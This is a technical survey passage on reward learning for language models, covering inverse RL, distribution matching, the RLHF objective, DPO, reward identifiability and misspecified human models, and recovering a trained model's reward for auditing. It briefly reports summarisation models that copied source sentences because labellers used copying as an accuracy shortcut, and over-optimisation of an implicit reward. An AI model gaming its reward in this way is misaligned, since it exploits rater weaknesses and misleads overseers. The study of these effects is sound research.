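Boularias and colleagues estimate the expected features by reweighting sampled trajectories. The transition probabilities cancel from the weights, so the method needs no model of the environment. On a simulated grid of 2,500 squares where moves often failed, ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories were enough to recover a reward similar to the true one. A maximum-entropy method that first had to learn the transitions failed to recover the large reward at the goal. Because P here covers whole trajectories, the method also tilts the probabilities of random transitions, as the 2008 path model does, but text generation has no random transitions.

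### Stating the averages instead of observing them

The averages need not come from a demonstrator. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, let a designer choose them. One of their models, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women only 7.4% of the time, and they asked for 50%. The odds must then rise from 0.08 to 1, so θ = log 12.5 = 2.53, and every biography of a woman gains a factor of 12.5 over every biography of a man. The divergence from the base model is 0.65 nats. Any other distribution c with half its biographies about women is further away, because

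KL(c‖π₀) = KL(c‖P) + KL(P‖π₀)

A designer can also require that every answer have some property, such as being about sports. The weight then goes to infinity and the tilt becomes ordinary conditioning, which removes the answers that lack the property and leaves the odds among the rest unchanged.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, hold that a reward for single texts cannot express a requirement such as 50% of biographies being about women. Such a reward cannot state the requirement directly, but a reward of 2.53β for each biography of a woman gives exactly the same tilted policy as the requirement does. Someone has to solve for the 2.53, because it depends on how often the base model's biographies are about women. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), calls distribution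 matching strictly more general than RLHF. Distribution matching gives more freedom in how to specify the target and which divergence to minimise, but it adds no new targets, since every distribution with the same possible outputs as π₀ is a tilt of π₀ for some reward.

Khalifa and colleagues minimise the forward KL, from the target to the policy. They sample texts from a proposal distribution q, initially the base model, and raise the log-probability of each text y in proportion to its target weight divided by q(y). The trained policy replaces q whenever it gets closer to the target than q is. Training brought the share of women's biographies to about 36%, against a goal of 50%. In a run with four constraints, biographies of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% against a goal of 40%, and those of sportspeople fell from 19.5% to 11.9% against a goal of 10%.

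### The three answers in reverse

Suppose we observe the tilted policy from the three-answer example at β = 1 and want the rewards back.

| Answer | Base model | Tilted policy | Log-ratio | Log-ratio plus log Z | Inferred reward if the base were uniform (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.400 | −0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.389 | 0.44 | 1 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.211 | 1.44 | 2 | −0.64 |

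The log-ratios give the rewards up to a constant, log Z, which is 0.56 here. If the temperature β were not 1, we would also have to multiply the log-ratios by β, which we can't infer from the answers alone.

The last column shows the result of applying the original method to the same behaviour, assuming all answers were equally likely beforehand. The method ranks C last, although C has the highest reward, because C is still the rarest answer after the tilt. Without the base model, we can't tell that C was four times rarer before the tilt. A fitted reward therefore describes how a policy differs from its base, so if we are wrong about the base, we will also be wrong about the reward.

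### From melodies to RLHF

The other route, from reward to behaviour, was applied to sequence models in work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network that predicted the next note of a melody and trained a copy to follow rules of music theory. They took their objective, expected reward minus the KL divergence from the original network, from the control theory of Todorov and Kappen. From it they derived soft Bellman equations for sequences, in which adding a note has a deterministic outcome. They remarked that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is KL control with a flat prior.

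Jaques and colleagues compared this with a simpler scheme that adds the original network's log-probability to the reward and runs ordinary Q-learning. The simpler scheme lacks only an entropy term, but without it the best policy is deterministic. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the simpler scheme scores the answers −0.36, −0.39 and −1.00, so it always picks A, the answer with the lowest reward. Jaques and colleagues had to add randomness back when generating melodies. Listeners found the tuned models' melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

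Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced hand-written rules with a reward learned from people. Labellers saw four continuations of a text and picked the best, because early tests had shown that people could not give consistent numerical scores. A four-way version of the Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a reward model r. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on

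r(y) − β log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

whose average under π is the penalised objective J. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Later RLHF systems for summarising text and following instructions kept the same kind of objective.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to provide an entropy bonus, to keep the policy where the reward model is valid, and, in the style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic, since they asked labellers only about style. This last use fits the Bayesian reading well, because the base model supplies information that the reward lacks. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description. This adjustment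 fits the optimisation view, in which β is a control on the output, better than the Bayesian reading, in which β is the strength of some evidence.

Their paper states the tilted policy as the optimum without deriving it. The connection to inference came three years later.

### The variational bound, and two ways to fail

Korbak and colleagues derive the RLHF objective from control as inference. They let exp(r(y)) be the probability that a whole answer y counts as good, as Levine does for single steps. The probability that the base model gives a good answer is then Z at β = 1, and J is the variational lower bound on log Z. In their example, r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the tilted policy is the base model's posterior over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

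It therefore helps to decide what distribution one wants before deciding how to approximate it, since a bad result can come from a bad target or a bad approximation. The target might be an exponential tilt or a filter that excludes texts with curse words. One can approximate it by training a new policy or by sampling, for instance by generating texts and discarding the unacceptable ones.

The experiments of Khalifa and colleagues include a case of each. They used a classifier that accepts or rejects texts as "very positive", and drew 10,000 samples from each trained policy. One policy was trained to maximise the average of the base model's probability times the classifier's output (1 for accept, 0 for reject). All 10,000 of its samples were the same text, a message thanking readers for supporting journalism. The fault lay in the objective, which is maximised by always producing the most probable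 text that the classifier accepts. The simpler scheme in *Sequence Tutor* has the same flaw.

A second policy, trained with Ziegler's KL-penalised method, produced that text 4,418 times. This time the failure must have come from the approximation, not the target. Two accepted texts have the same reward, so the tilted policy keeps them at their base-model odds, and no temperature can make one of them crowd out the others. Someone looking only at the samples would have diagnosed both policies as collapsed.

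### Does divergence minimisation explain RLHF's success?

Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. They point to what they call a double dissociation. Maximising reward without a KL term ruins a language model, while minimising a KL divergence works even without reinforcement learning, as in the forward-KL method and ordinary supervised training.

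Part of the support for this is solid. The forward-KL method really is a different kind of procedure. Its update looks like a reinforcement learning update in which the reward of a text is its target weight divided by the policy's own probability. But Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues point out that training does not maximise this quantity. Its average under the policy is

Σ π(y) × π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) = Z

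which is the same for every policy, so there is nothing to maximise. The KL penalty in RLHF also makes the reward depend on the policy, but there the extra term in the gradient averages to zero, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm applies unchanged.

More recent evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning algorithms are not needed. One can sample answers from the base model, weight each by exp(r/β), and train on them as if they were good examples, which minimises the forward KL to the tilted policy. In experiments on Qwen3 models with matched budgets, Fan found that this method performed about as well as standard baselines. The method depends on the samples covering the target policy. When coverage was good, methods with equally fine-grained learning signals made nearly identical updates, but their updates diverged when coverage was poor.

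The conclusion still doesn't follow, because although the forward-KL method doesn't use reward maximisation as a procedure, its target contains the reward. If the reward is also removed from the target, minimising the divergence returns the base model, which earns 0.35 in the three-answer example. The method needs both the reward and the minimisation. For RLHF, the two descriptions are equivalent, since J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆) holds for every policy, so no experiment that trains on J can show which of them accounts for the result.

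An experiment could compare the two directions of the divergence by giving both methods the same target. Khalifa and colleagues came close to this. Averaged over 17 tasks, Ziegler's method earned slightly more reward than theirs, while their policies were more varied and trained more stably. But they measured closeness to the filter, which is the tilt in the limit of zero temperature, whereas Ziegler's method targets a tilt with a positive temperature. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the different targets.

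The argument also assumes that a language model should keep a spread of answers. Korbak and colleagues concede that for translation or summarisation one might want only the best output. They reply that a full distribution still lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable translation is often a poor one. However, the second reply is about the model's most probable translation, whereas a policy that maximised a perfect reward would return the best one.

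During RLHF training, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and the tilt formula only partly explains this. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this relation compares finished policies at different temperatures, whereas the observed curve follows a single training run, and the theory does not imply that the run passes through those policies.

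### DPO: solving the tilt for the reward

RLHF fits a reward to comparisons and then searches for its tilted policy. DPO does both at once by writing the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the term β log Z cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])

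where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute, and the sum with more terms than anyone could add up has gone. Training chooses the policy that makes the recorded judgements most probable. In the three-answer example, the log-ratios of C and A are 1.44 and −0.56. Their difference is 2, so the tilted policy predicts that people prefer C to A 88% of the time, as the original rewards do.

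Write m for the difference inside σ, with the preferred answer first. The gradient of the loss −log σ(m) is

−β σ(−m) [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Each comparison pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down. At the start π equals π₀, so m is zero and the factor σ(−m) is ½. The factor shrinks as the policy learns to predict the judgement correctly.

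The partition function cancels under any model of judgement that uses only the difference in reward, not just the logistic curve, as long as the two answers share a prompt. If a rater compared answers to different prompts, two different partition functions would remain.

The same substitution shows how DPO relates to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. When the latter uses a base model π₀, the log-likelihood of a demonstrated answer is r(y)/β + log π₀(y) − log Z. Substituting the formula for r(y) leaves only log π(y), and maximising that is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, or behavioural cloning. So when nothing restricts the reward, supervised fine-tuning fits a reward to demonstrations in the same sense that DPO fits one to comparisons. Whether either method should replace a separate reward model depends partly on whether training can sample new answers from the policy.

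Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, developed a similar method in robotics at about the same time. As in *IQ-Learn*, they compute the reward from a Q-function instead of learning it separately, but they fit Q so that these rewards predict people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. When there is only one decision, their method reduces to DPO.

Inverse Preference Learning needs a penalty on the size of the rewards because Q could otherwise grow without limit during training. Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step raises Q but leaves comparisons between equally long trajectory segments unchanged. DPO needs no extra penalty because its implicit reward r̂ = β log(π/π₀) always satisfies Σ π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) = 1. This condition, which holds because the policy's probabilities add up to one, fixes the constant.

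### Logits as soft values

DPO as derived above treats an answer as one choice, but a language model writes it token by token. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, repeats the derivation for tokens. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with a added. They count the base model's log-probability as part of the value of a token:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π₀(a|s) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

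π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β)

A language model already has this structure. For each possible next token it computes a number, the logit, and it turns logits into probabilities by dividing them by a temperature, exponentiating and normalising. If we take the logits as Q, then V is β times the logarithm of the normalising sum. Combining the first and third equations gives

β log [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

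The log-ratio of a token is its advantage, or how much better it is to write that token than to follow the soft-optimal policy from s, after allowing for the base model. When we sum the log-ratios over a whole answer, the intermediate V terms cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus V of the prompt. V of the prompt is β log Z, which drops out when we compare two answers to the same prompt, as before.

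The difference between a reward and an advantage shows up in the example where B and C share a first token.

| Answer | True reward, first token | True reward, last token | Log-ratio, first token | Log-ratio, last token | Sum of log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.44 |

The shared token has a reward of 0, but its log-ratio is positive because it makes better answers possible. B's last token has a negative log-ratio despite its reward of 1, because C was still available at that point. The log-ratios are thus a shaped version of the reward, where the shaping adds and subtracts V, a function of the state. They lead to the same policy and the same predicted comparisons as the original reward.

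This suggests that a model trained only on judgements of whole answers could locate the good and bad parts of an answer. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that DPO had trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a 38k salary offer for an entry-level job, and changed it to mention an offer of 250k and a management position. The log-ratios picked out the altered words and stayed at similar values for the others. They describe this evidence as qualitative, and a handful of examples can't show how often the method would find an error.

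They also proved that searching for the text with the highest reward plus β times its base log-probability is the same as searching for the most probable text under the tilted policy. On 256 test prompts, a search that kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen one by 10 to 15%. Wider searches gave much longer summaries and did worse, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation of the implicit reward. A more thorough search can also do worse when the reward is perfect, because the most probable text under the tilted policy can have a low reward. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the most probable answer is A, which has the lowest reward.

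The log-ratios also explain why the probability of the preferred answers often falls during DPO training, which had puzzled people who use the method. Averaged over the base model's own answers, the implicit reward is −β KL(π₀‖π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the base model. People commonly fine-tune the base model on the preferred answers before DPO. To the extent that its outputs then resemble those answers, the log-ratios of the preferred answers must fall on average, and training moves probability to texts outside the data.

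### Every language model is optimal for some reward

The equations for Q and V also give a reward for any given policy. Any language model π is the tilted policy for the reward β log(π/π₀), where π₀ is any base model that allows the same outputs. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, and add that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

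The result holds for a model that writes nonsense, a model with random weights, and the base model itself, whose reward is zero everywhere. With three possible answers, a policy has two free probabilities and a reward has two free differences, so some reward always fits the policy perfectly. Being soft-optimal for a reward is therefore not evidence that a model has goals, or that the reward describes anything outside the model. The Q-values are also partly a matter of convention, because adding the same number to all the logits at one step changes Q but not the policy.

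A reward explains something only if its predictions could have been wrong. Ziebart and colleagues fitted 22 weights to taxi routes, and those weights could have failed to predict the trips held back from the fitting. A similar test for the implicit reward of a DPO policy is whether it predicts comparisons that were not in its training data.

### What demonstrations and comparisons assume about people

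To infer a reward from a demonstration, we have to know what the person would have done without any preference. The last column of the first table shows what happens when we get this default wrong. For text, a base model serves as the default, but people write demonstrations using their own habits and abilities, and there is no reason to expect these to match a language model's statistics. We also have to assume that the person can do the task. Someone who can't write a sonnet will write something else, and we would wrongly infer that this was what they wanted.

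Comparing answers avoids both assumptions. The base model does not appear in the Bradley-Terry formula, so people should prefer C to A 88% of the time, no matter how rarely a model produces C. A rater also only has to recognise a good answer, not write one.

Learning a reward from comparisons assumes that people judge reliably and that how often they disagree measures how much better one answer is. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two RLHF projects. If every pair of answers had the same gap in reward, 72% agreement would mean that each annotator picks the better answer 83% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.6 under the Bradley-Terry model. But the same agreement rate would arise if nobody made mistakes and 83% of annotators truly preferred one answer while 17% preferred the other. The model fits the same reward in both cases,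 but in the second case that reward doesn't describe any individual annotator's preferences.

Judgements can also err in a consistent direction, and averaging doesn't remove that error. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick check of accuracy, a shortcut that a person writing a summary would not need.

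The two kinds of data also differ in whether the designer has to choose the temperature β. Fitting a demonstrator's behaviour determines r/β as a whole, because that behaviour is itself the target. Comparisons determine r on a scale set by how inconsistent the raters are, and the designer then divides it by a β that has nothing to do with the raters. The exponential in the Bradley-Terry model describes how people make judgements, while the one in the tilted policy comes from the penalty on leaving the base model. DPO combines the two in one formula, but evidence that the Bradley-Terry model describes raters well is not evidence for the exponential form of the policy.

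## Can behaviour and comparisons identify the reward?

When we infer a reward from choices, several rewards may fit the choices equally well. Separately, the assumed link between reward and choice may be wrong, in which case the best-fitting reward can be far from the true one.

### What a soft-optimal policy leaves open

A soft-optimal agent's choices depend on Q, which adds the immediate reward of an action to the value of what follows. Watching the agent reveals the sum but not its parts. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, choose any function v of the state, and set

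r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

We can check that π is soft-optimal for this reward by using v as the value of the next state in the soft Bellman equation. The terms in v(s′) cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing Q by β, exponentiating and summing over actions gives exp(v(s)/β), because the policy's probabilities add up to one. So V(s) = v(s), and exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β) = π(a|s). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that when γ is below one, each v has exactly one reward for which π is soft-optimal with value function v. The policy therefore fixes the reward only up to shaping. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk free numbers and a policy has n(k − 1), and the n values of v make up the difference.

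Observing behaviour under the same reward in a second environment, or with a different discount factor, can help identify the reward. Suppose an agent can take A, which gives reward x and ends the task, or B, which gives y now and z at the next step. At β = 1, the log-odds of choosing B over A are y + γz − x. If they are 0.8 at γ = 0.9, then z could be 1 with y − x = −0.1, or z could be 0 with y − x = 0.8. If a second agent with the same reward and β but γ = 0.5 has log-odds of 0.4, subtracting its equation from the first gives 0.4z = 0.4, so z = 1.

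Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two environments with different discount rates or transitions determine the reward up to a constant, unless a non-constant shaping in one has the same effect as a shaping in the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same condition by finding when two shaped rewards can both fit. In practice the environments have to differ a good deal. If the discount rates in the example were 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two log-odds would change the estimate of z by 1.

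### Which data leave which rewards open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward would leave various kinds of data unchanged, assuming unlimited data. Besides shaping, they consider redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The table leaves out changes to transitions that never occur.

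| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Actions of an optimal agent | Any that keep the same actions optimal |
| Actions of a soft-optimal agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same v for every starting state |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of any fragments | None |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | Rescaling, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero |

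Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the reward than raters who never do, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two rewards are. In the three-answer example, error-free raters would rank C above B above A whether the rewards were 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. Yet at β = 1 the tilted policy gives C a probability of 0.21 with the first set of rewards and 0.999 with the second. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

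### Dividing an answer's reward among its tokens

In the token-level version of DPO, all the value terms except the one at the prompt cancelled when we added them up over a whole answer. The same happens here for any v that is zero once the answer is over. The policy therefore fixes the total reward of an answer up to a constant for each prompt, but we can choose v freely for every partial answer. Comparisons of complete answers to the same prompt also leave us free to choose v in this way.

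The rows below use the earlier example in which B and C share a first token. The tokens of A have no reward, and each row gives B a total reward of 1 and C a total reward of 2.

| Division of the reward | Shared first token | Last token of B | Last token of C | Probability of shared token | The same if answers stop after one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
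| Early credit | 5 | −4 | −3 | 0.60 | 0.985 |
| Early penalty | −5 | 6 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.003 |

At β = 1 the three divisions give the same tilted policy for complete answers, so no amount of data on complete answers could distinguish them. Their policies differ completely if a new length limit cuts answers off after one token. The token log-ratios that Rafailov and colleagues used to find errors in a summary are another such division, so they need not match what raters disliked about the words themselves.

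The second environment needed to identify the reward is hard to find for text, because adding a token always has the same effect. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough if the reward doesn't change over time and the task has a deadline, because behaviour near the deadline depends less on the future. But this requires a time step at which every state can be reached, and partial answers of different lengths can't be reached at the same step.

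Comparisons of partial answers would in principle determine the division, but the rater would have to judge each one only by its reward so far. A person shown half an answer will naturally think about where it is going, so their judgment will include v again.

### When the ambiguity does harm

If the learned reward is used to train a policy in the same environment, shaping and redistribution do no harm, because every reward that fits leads to the same policy. The constant for each prompt matters only if someone compares scores across prompts, for example to find the requests a model handles worst. A reward model could give a mediocre answer to one prompt a 3 and an excellent answer to another a −1 without contradicting any comparison in its training data.

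Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a rule fitted to past behaviour may not predict what they do next. The right reward might predict it, but different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome fits the same behaviour as 101 for X and −99 for Y, because the action's expected reward is 1 in both cases. If the action leads to X 60% of the time in a new environment, its expected reward is still 1 under the first reward but 21 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistributing reward across outcomes in this way can give an action any expected reward wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones.

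This is compatible with the result that two environments are enough, because the two results make different assumptions about the reward. Cao and colleagues let it depend only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution, while Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the outcome. So the guarantee of transfer comes partly from an assumption about the reward that we can't test from behaviour in one environment.

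Demonstrations also provide little information about the reward in situations that the demonstrator never reached. Gleave and Toyer point out that asking people to compare behaviour in those situations can avoid this ambiguity, though this takes more effort from them.

### The red bus and the blue bus

All of these results assume that people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). The standard counterexample is a commuter who likes driving and taking a red bus equally, and does each half the time. Then a blue bus, identical except for its colour, starts running on the same route. The exponential model gives each option a third, so the share of trips by bus rises from one half to two thirds. A real commuter would more likely drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

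If we fit the exponential model to those choices at β = 1, we infer that driving is worth log 2 = 0.69 more than either bus, although the commuter likes all three equally. If the blue bus then stops running, the fitted model predicts that the commuter will drive 67% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

If the base model gives driving 0.5 and each bus 0.25, equal rewards fit exactly, so the error in the reward is gone. But the model still predicts the wrong choices when only the red bus runs. Under any exponential tilt, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, so driving remains twice as likely as the red bus unless someone also changes the base model. Paraphrases cause the same problem in text. If a filter blocks one of two common wordings of an answer, renormalising spreads its probability over all the remaining responses in proportion to their probabilities,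 whereas a person with that answer in mind would use the other wording.

Comparing options in pairs avoids the duplicate-option problem but not every problem. If the blue bus costs a penny more, the commuter picks red over blue every time, yet still picks either bus over the car about half the time. No Bradley-Terry rewards fit both facts. Something similar may happen when two answers differ only in one wrong digit, because the better one is easy to pick even if the error is minor.

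The Bradley-Terry model can at least be tested, because it has to fit three measured probabilities with only two independent differences in reward. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so the model predicts that they prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

### Learning the reward and the biases together

People depart from the exponential model, but we can't learn both how they choose and what they want from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, a function that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any reward fits any behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. A taxi driver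 who takes the fastest route may want to arrive early and plan well, or may want to arrive late and plan as badly as possible. Watching the driver in more cities doesn't help, because the driver would take the same routes under either explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response to such results, makes matters worse. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. A planner that just outputs the behaviour, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, is hardly more complex than that description, while a realistic account of human biases is longer. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so the driver who wants to be late is about as simple as the one who wants to be early. The argument is partly informal, because the length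 of an explanation depends on the programming language, and a contrived language can make any explanation the shortest.

They conclude that we must assume something about how people plan, and that observation can't supply this assumption. They add that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so people must share some such assumptions. The exponential model is one, and it is enough to rule out the driver who plans badly on purpose. With comparisons, we can fairly safely assume that raters asked for the better answer try to pick it, but how their mistakes depend on the reward remains uncertain.

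### How errors in the human model spread

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the reward inferred with it ranks policies incorrectly. The maximum causal entropy model guarantees a correct ranking only when any error is confined to its temperature. The Boltzmann-rational model, which uses ordinary optimal values instead of soft values, has the same limit for the full ranking. But its inferred reward still gives the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and picks the best actions most often. No standard model is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities.

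That analysis treated a reward as either right or wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures error with the STARC distance, which ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for rewards that rank them in exactly opposite order. The paper proves that however small the error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can reach at least about 0.5 for some true rewards. Skalse and Abate had presumed two years earlier that a slightly wrong discount rate would give a roughly correct ranking.

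When large rewards nearly cancel, a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to an inferred reward that produces very different behaviour. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.90 can give up 900 units of reward now to receive 1,000 at the next step. The two are worth the same, so the person chooses at random. An observer who knows about the 1,000 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers that the trade requires giving up 910. At β = 1, an agent that plans with this inferred value and the true discount factor would refuse the trade with odds of 22,000 to 1. If it planned with 0.91 instead, it would be indifferent, like the person. A wrong reward can therefore imitate behaviour well if it is used with the same wrong assumptions that produced it.

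Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward under any continuous model. For example, a soft-optimal agent at β = 1 choosing between two options picks the first 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the second, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. These two rewards rank the options in opposite order, but telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about 100,000 choices. Getting the order wrong matters little if the person is almost indifferent, but it could matter a lot if the person cares and chooses very noisily. Behaviour alone can't distinguish those cases.

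These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid them. The results on discount rates and transitions also matter little for plain text generation, where developers know both exactly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a small bias that causes a large error, but it has to distort the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set. If log π is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least c, then

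expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL from the true policy to the assumed one

so a better model of people guarantees a tighter bound on the error. In tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward.

The bound is looser when c is smaller. For a choice between two options whose rewards differ by θ, the curvature at β = 1 is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better one. If θ can be as large as 2, c is 0.105, and a KL of 0.01 nats allows a typical error of up to 0.44. If θ can be as large as 5, c falls to 0.0066, and the same KL allows an error of 1.7. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data. Skalse and Abate object to this assumption. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters,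 because two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders.

Systematic biases are more worrying than random error. In one grid world in *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away to notice. An observer who assumes exponential choice concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. Across the simulated environments, observers who wrongly assumed exponential choice inferred the reward far less accurately than observers who knew the type of irrationality.

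Newer methods mostly keep the assumption of exponential choice. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combines comparisons with good and bad demonstrations, treating each good demonstration as an exponential choice over the agent's own attempts. The method outperformed earlier ones when feedback was scarce, and combining types of feedback often helped. But the comparisons were sampled from the exponential model, so the experiments can't show how the method performs when people choose differently.

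### Recovering the reward of a trained language model

An auditor might want to know what reward a developer used to train a language model. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward from a model's outputs. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, so they knew the true reward. Then they used the maximum-margin method to fit a reward that scored non-toxic outputs of each trained model above toxic outputs of its original version.

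According to the abstract, the recovered reward predicts human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. The test was to classify sentences as toxic or not, and the detailed results are 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Retraining the smaller model with the recovered reward cut its probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as the 6.7% achieved with the original reward. For the larger model, neither reward made much difference.

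This result is weaker evidence for auditing than the accuracy suggests. Joselowitz and colleagues had already sorted the examples by toxicity, which provided part of the answer. An auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know how to sort them. The recovered reward was also far from unique. Eight versions from different stages of one run classified sentences about equally well, but some heavily penalised toxic sentences and others heavily rewarded non-toxic ones. Part of that difference may be only an added constant, which doesn't affect training.

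An auditor with access to the probabilities of both the trained model and its base could skip the fitting and use the log-ratios of those probabilities, as in the three-answer example, provided training reached the tilted policy.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs of outputs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method makes the reward meet stricter demands on these pairs, so fewer rewards fit. When they used the recovered reward to retrain a 360-million-parameter model, its toxicity rate fell to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard methods and 4% for the true reward.

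However, a smaller set of candidate rewards is not necessarily a better one. If the true reward scores two outputs almost equally, requiring a wide gap between their scores excludes the true reward. The results for a 410-million-parameter model suggest this is a real risk. The table shows the probability that each recovered reward scores a preferred output above a rejected one, and its distance from the true reward on a version of the STARC metric that runs from 0 to 2.

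| Method | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, using true labels to find failures | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, using small margins to find failures | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version that ranks outputs best is further from the true reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that it has the lowest distance, which contradicts their figures. An auditor would have to use this version or something like it, because the version closest to the true reward needs labels that an auditor wouldn't have.

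### Why prediction and imitation need less

Many uses of a reward don't require the true one. A model that predicts a taxi driver's route on familiar roads only needs the right route probabilities, and the reward weights are a convenient way to store them. Skalse and Abate accept that the learned reward need not match the demonstrator's intentions when the goal is imitation. Joselowitz and colleagues count the ambiguity as an advantage, since a developer can choose among several rewards that fit.

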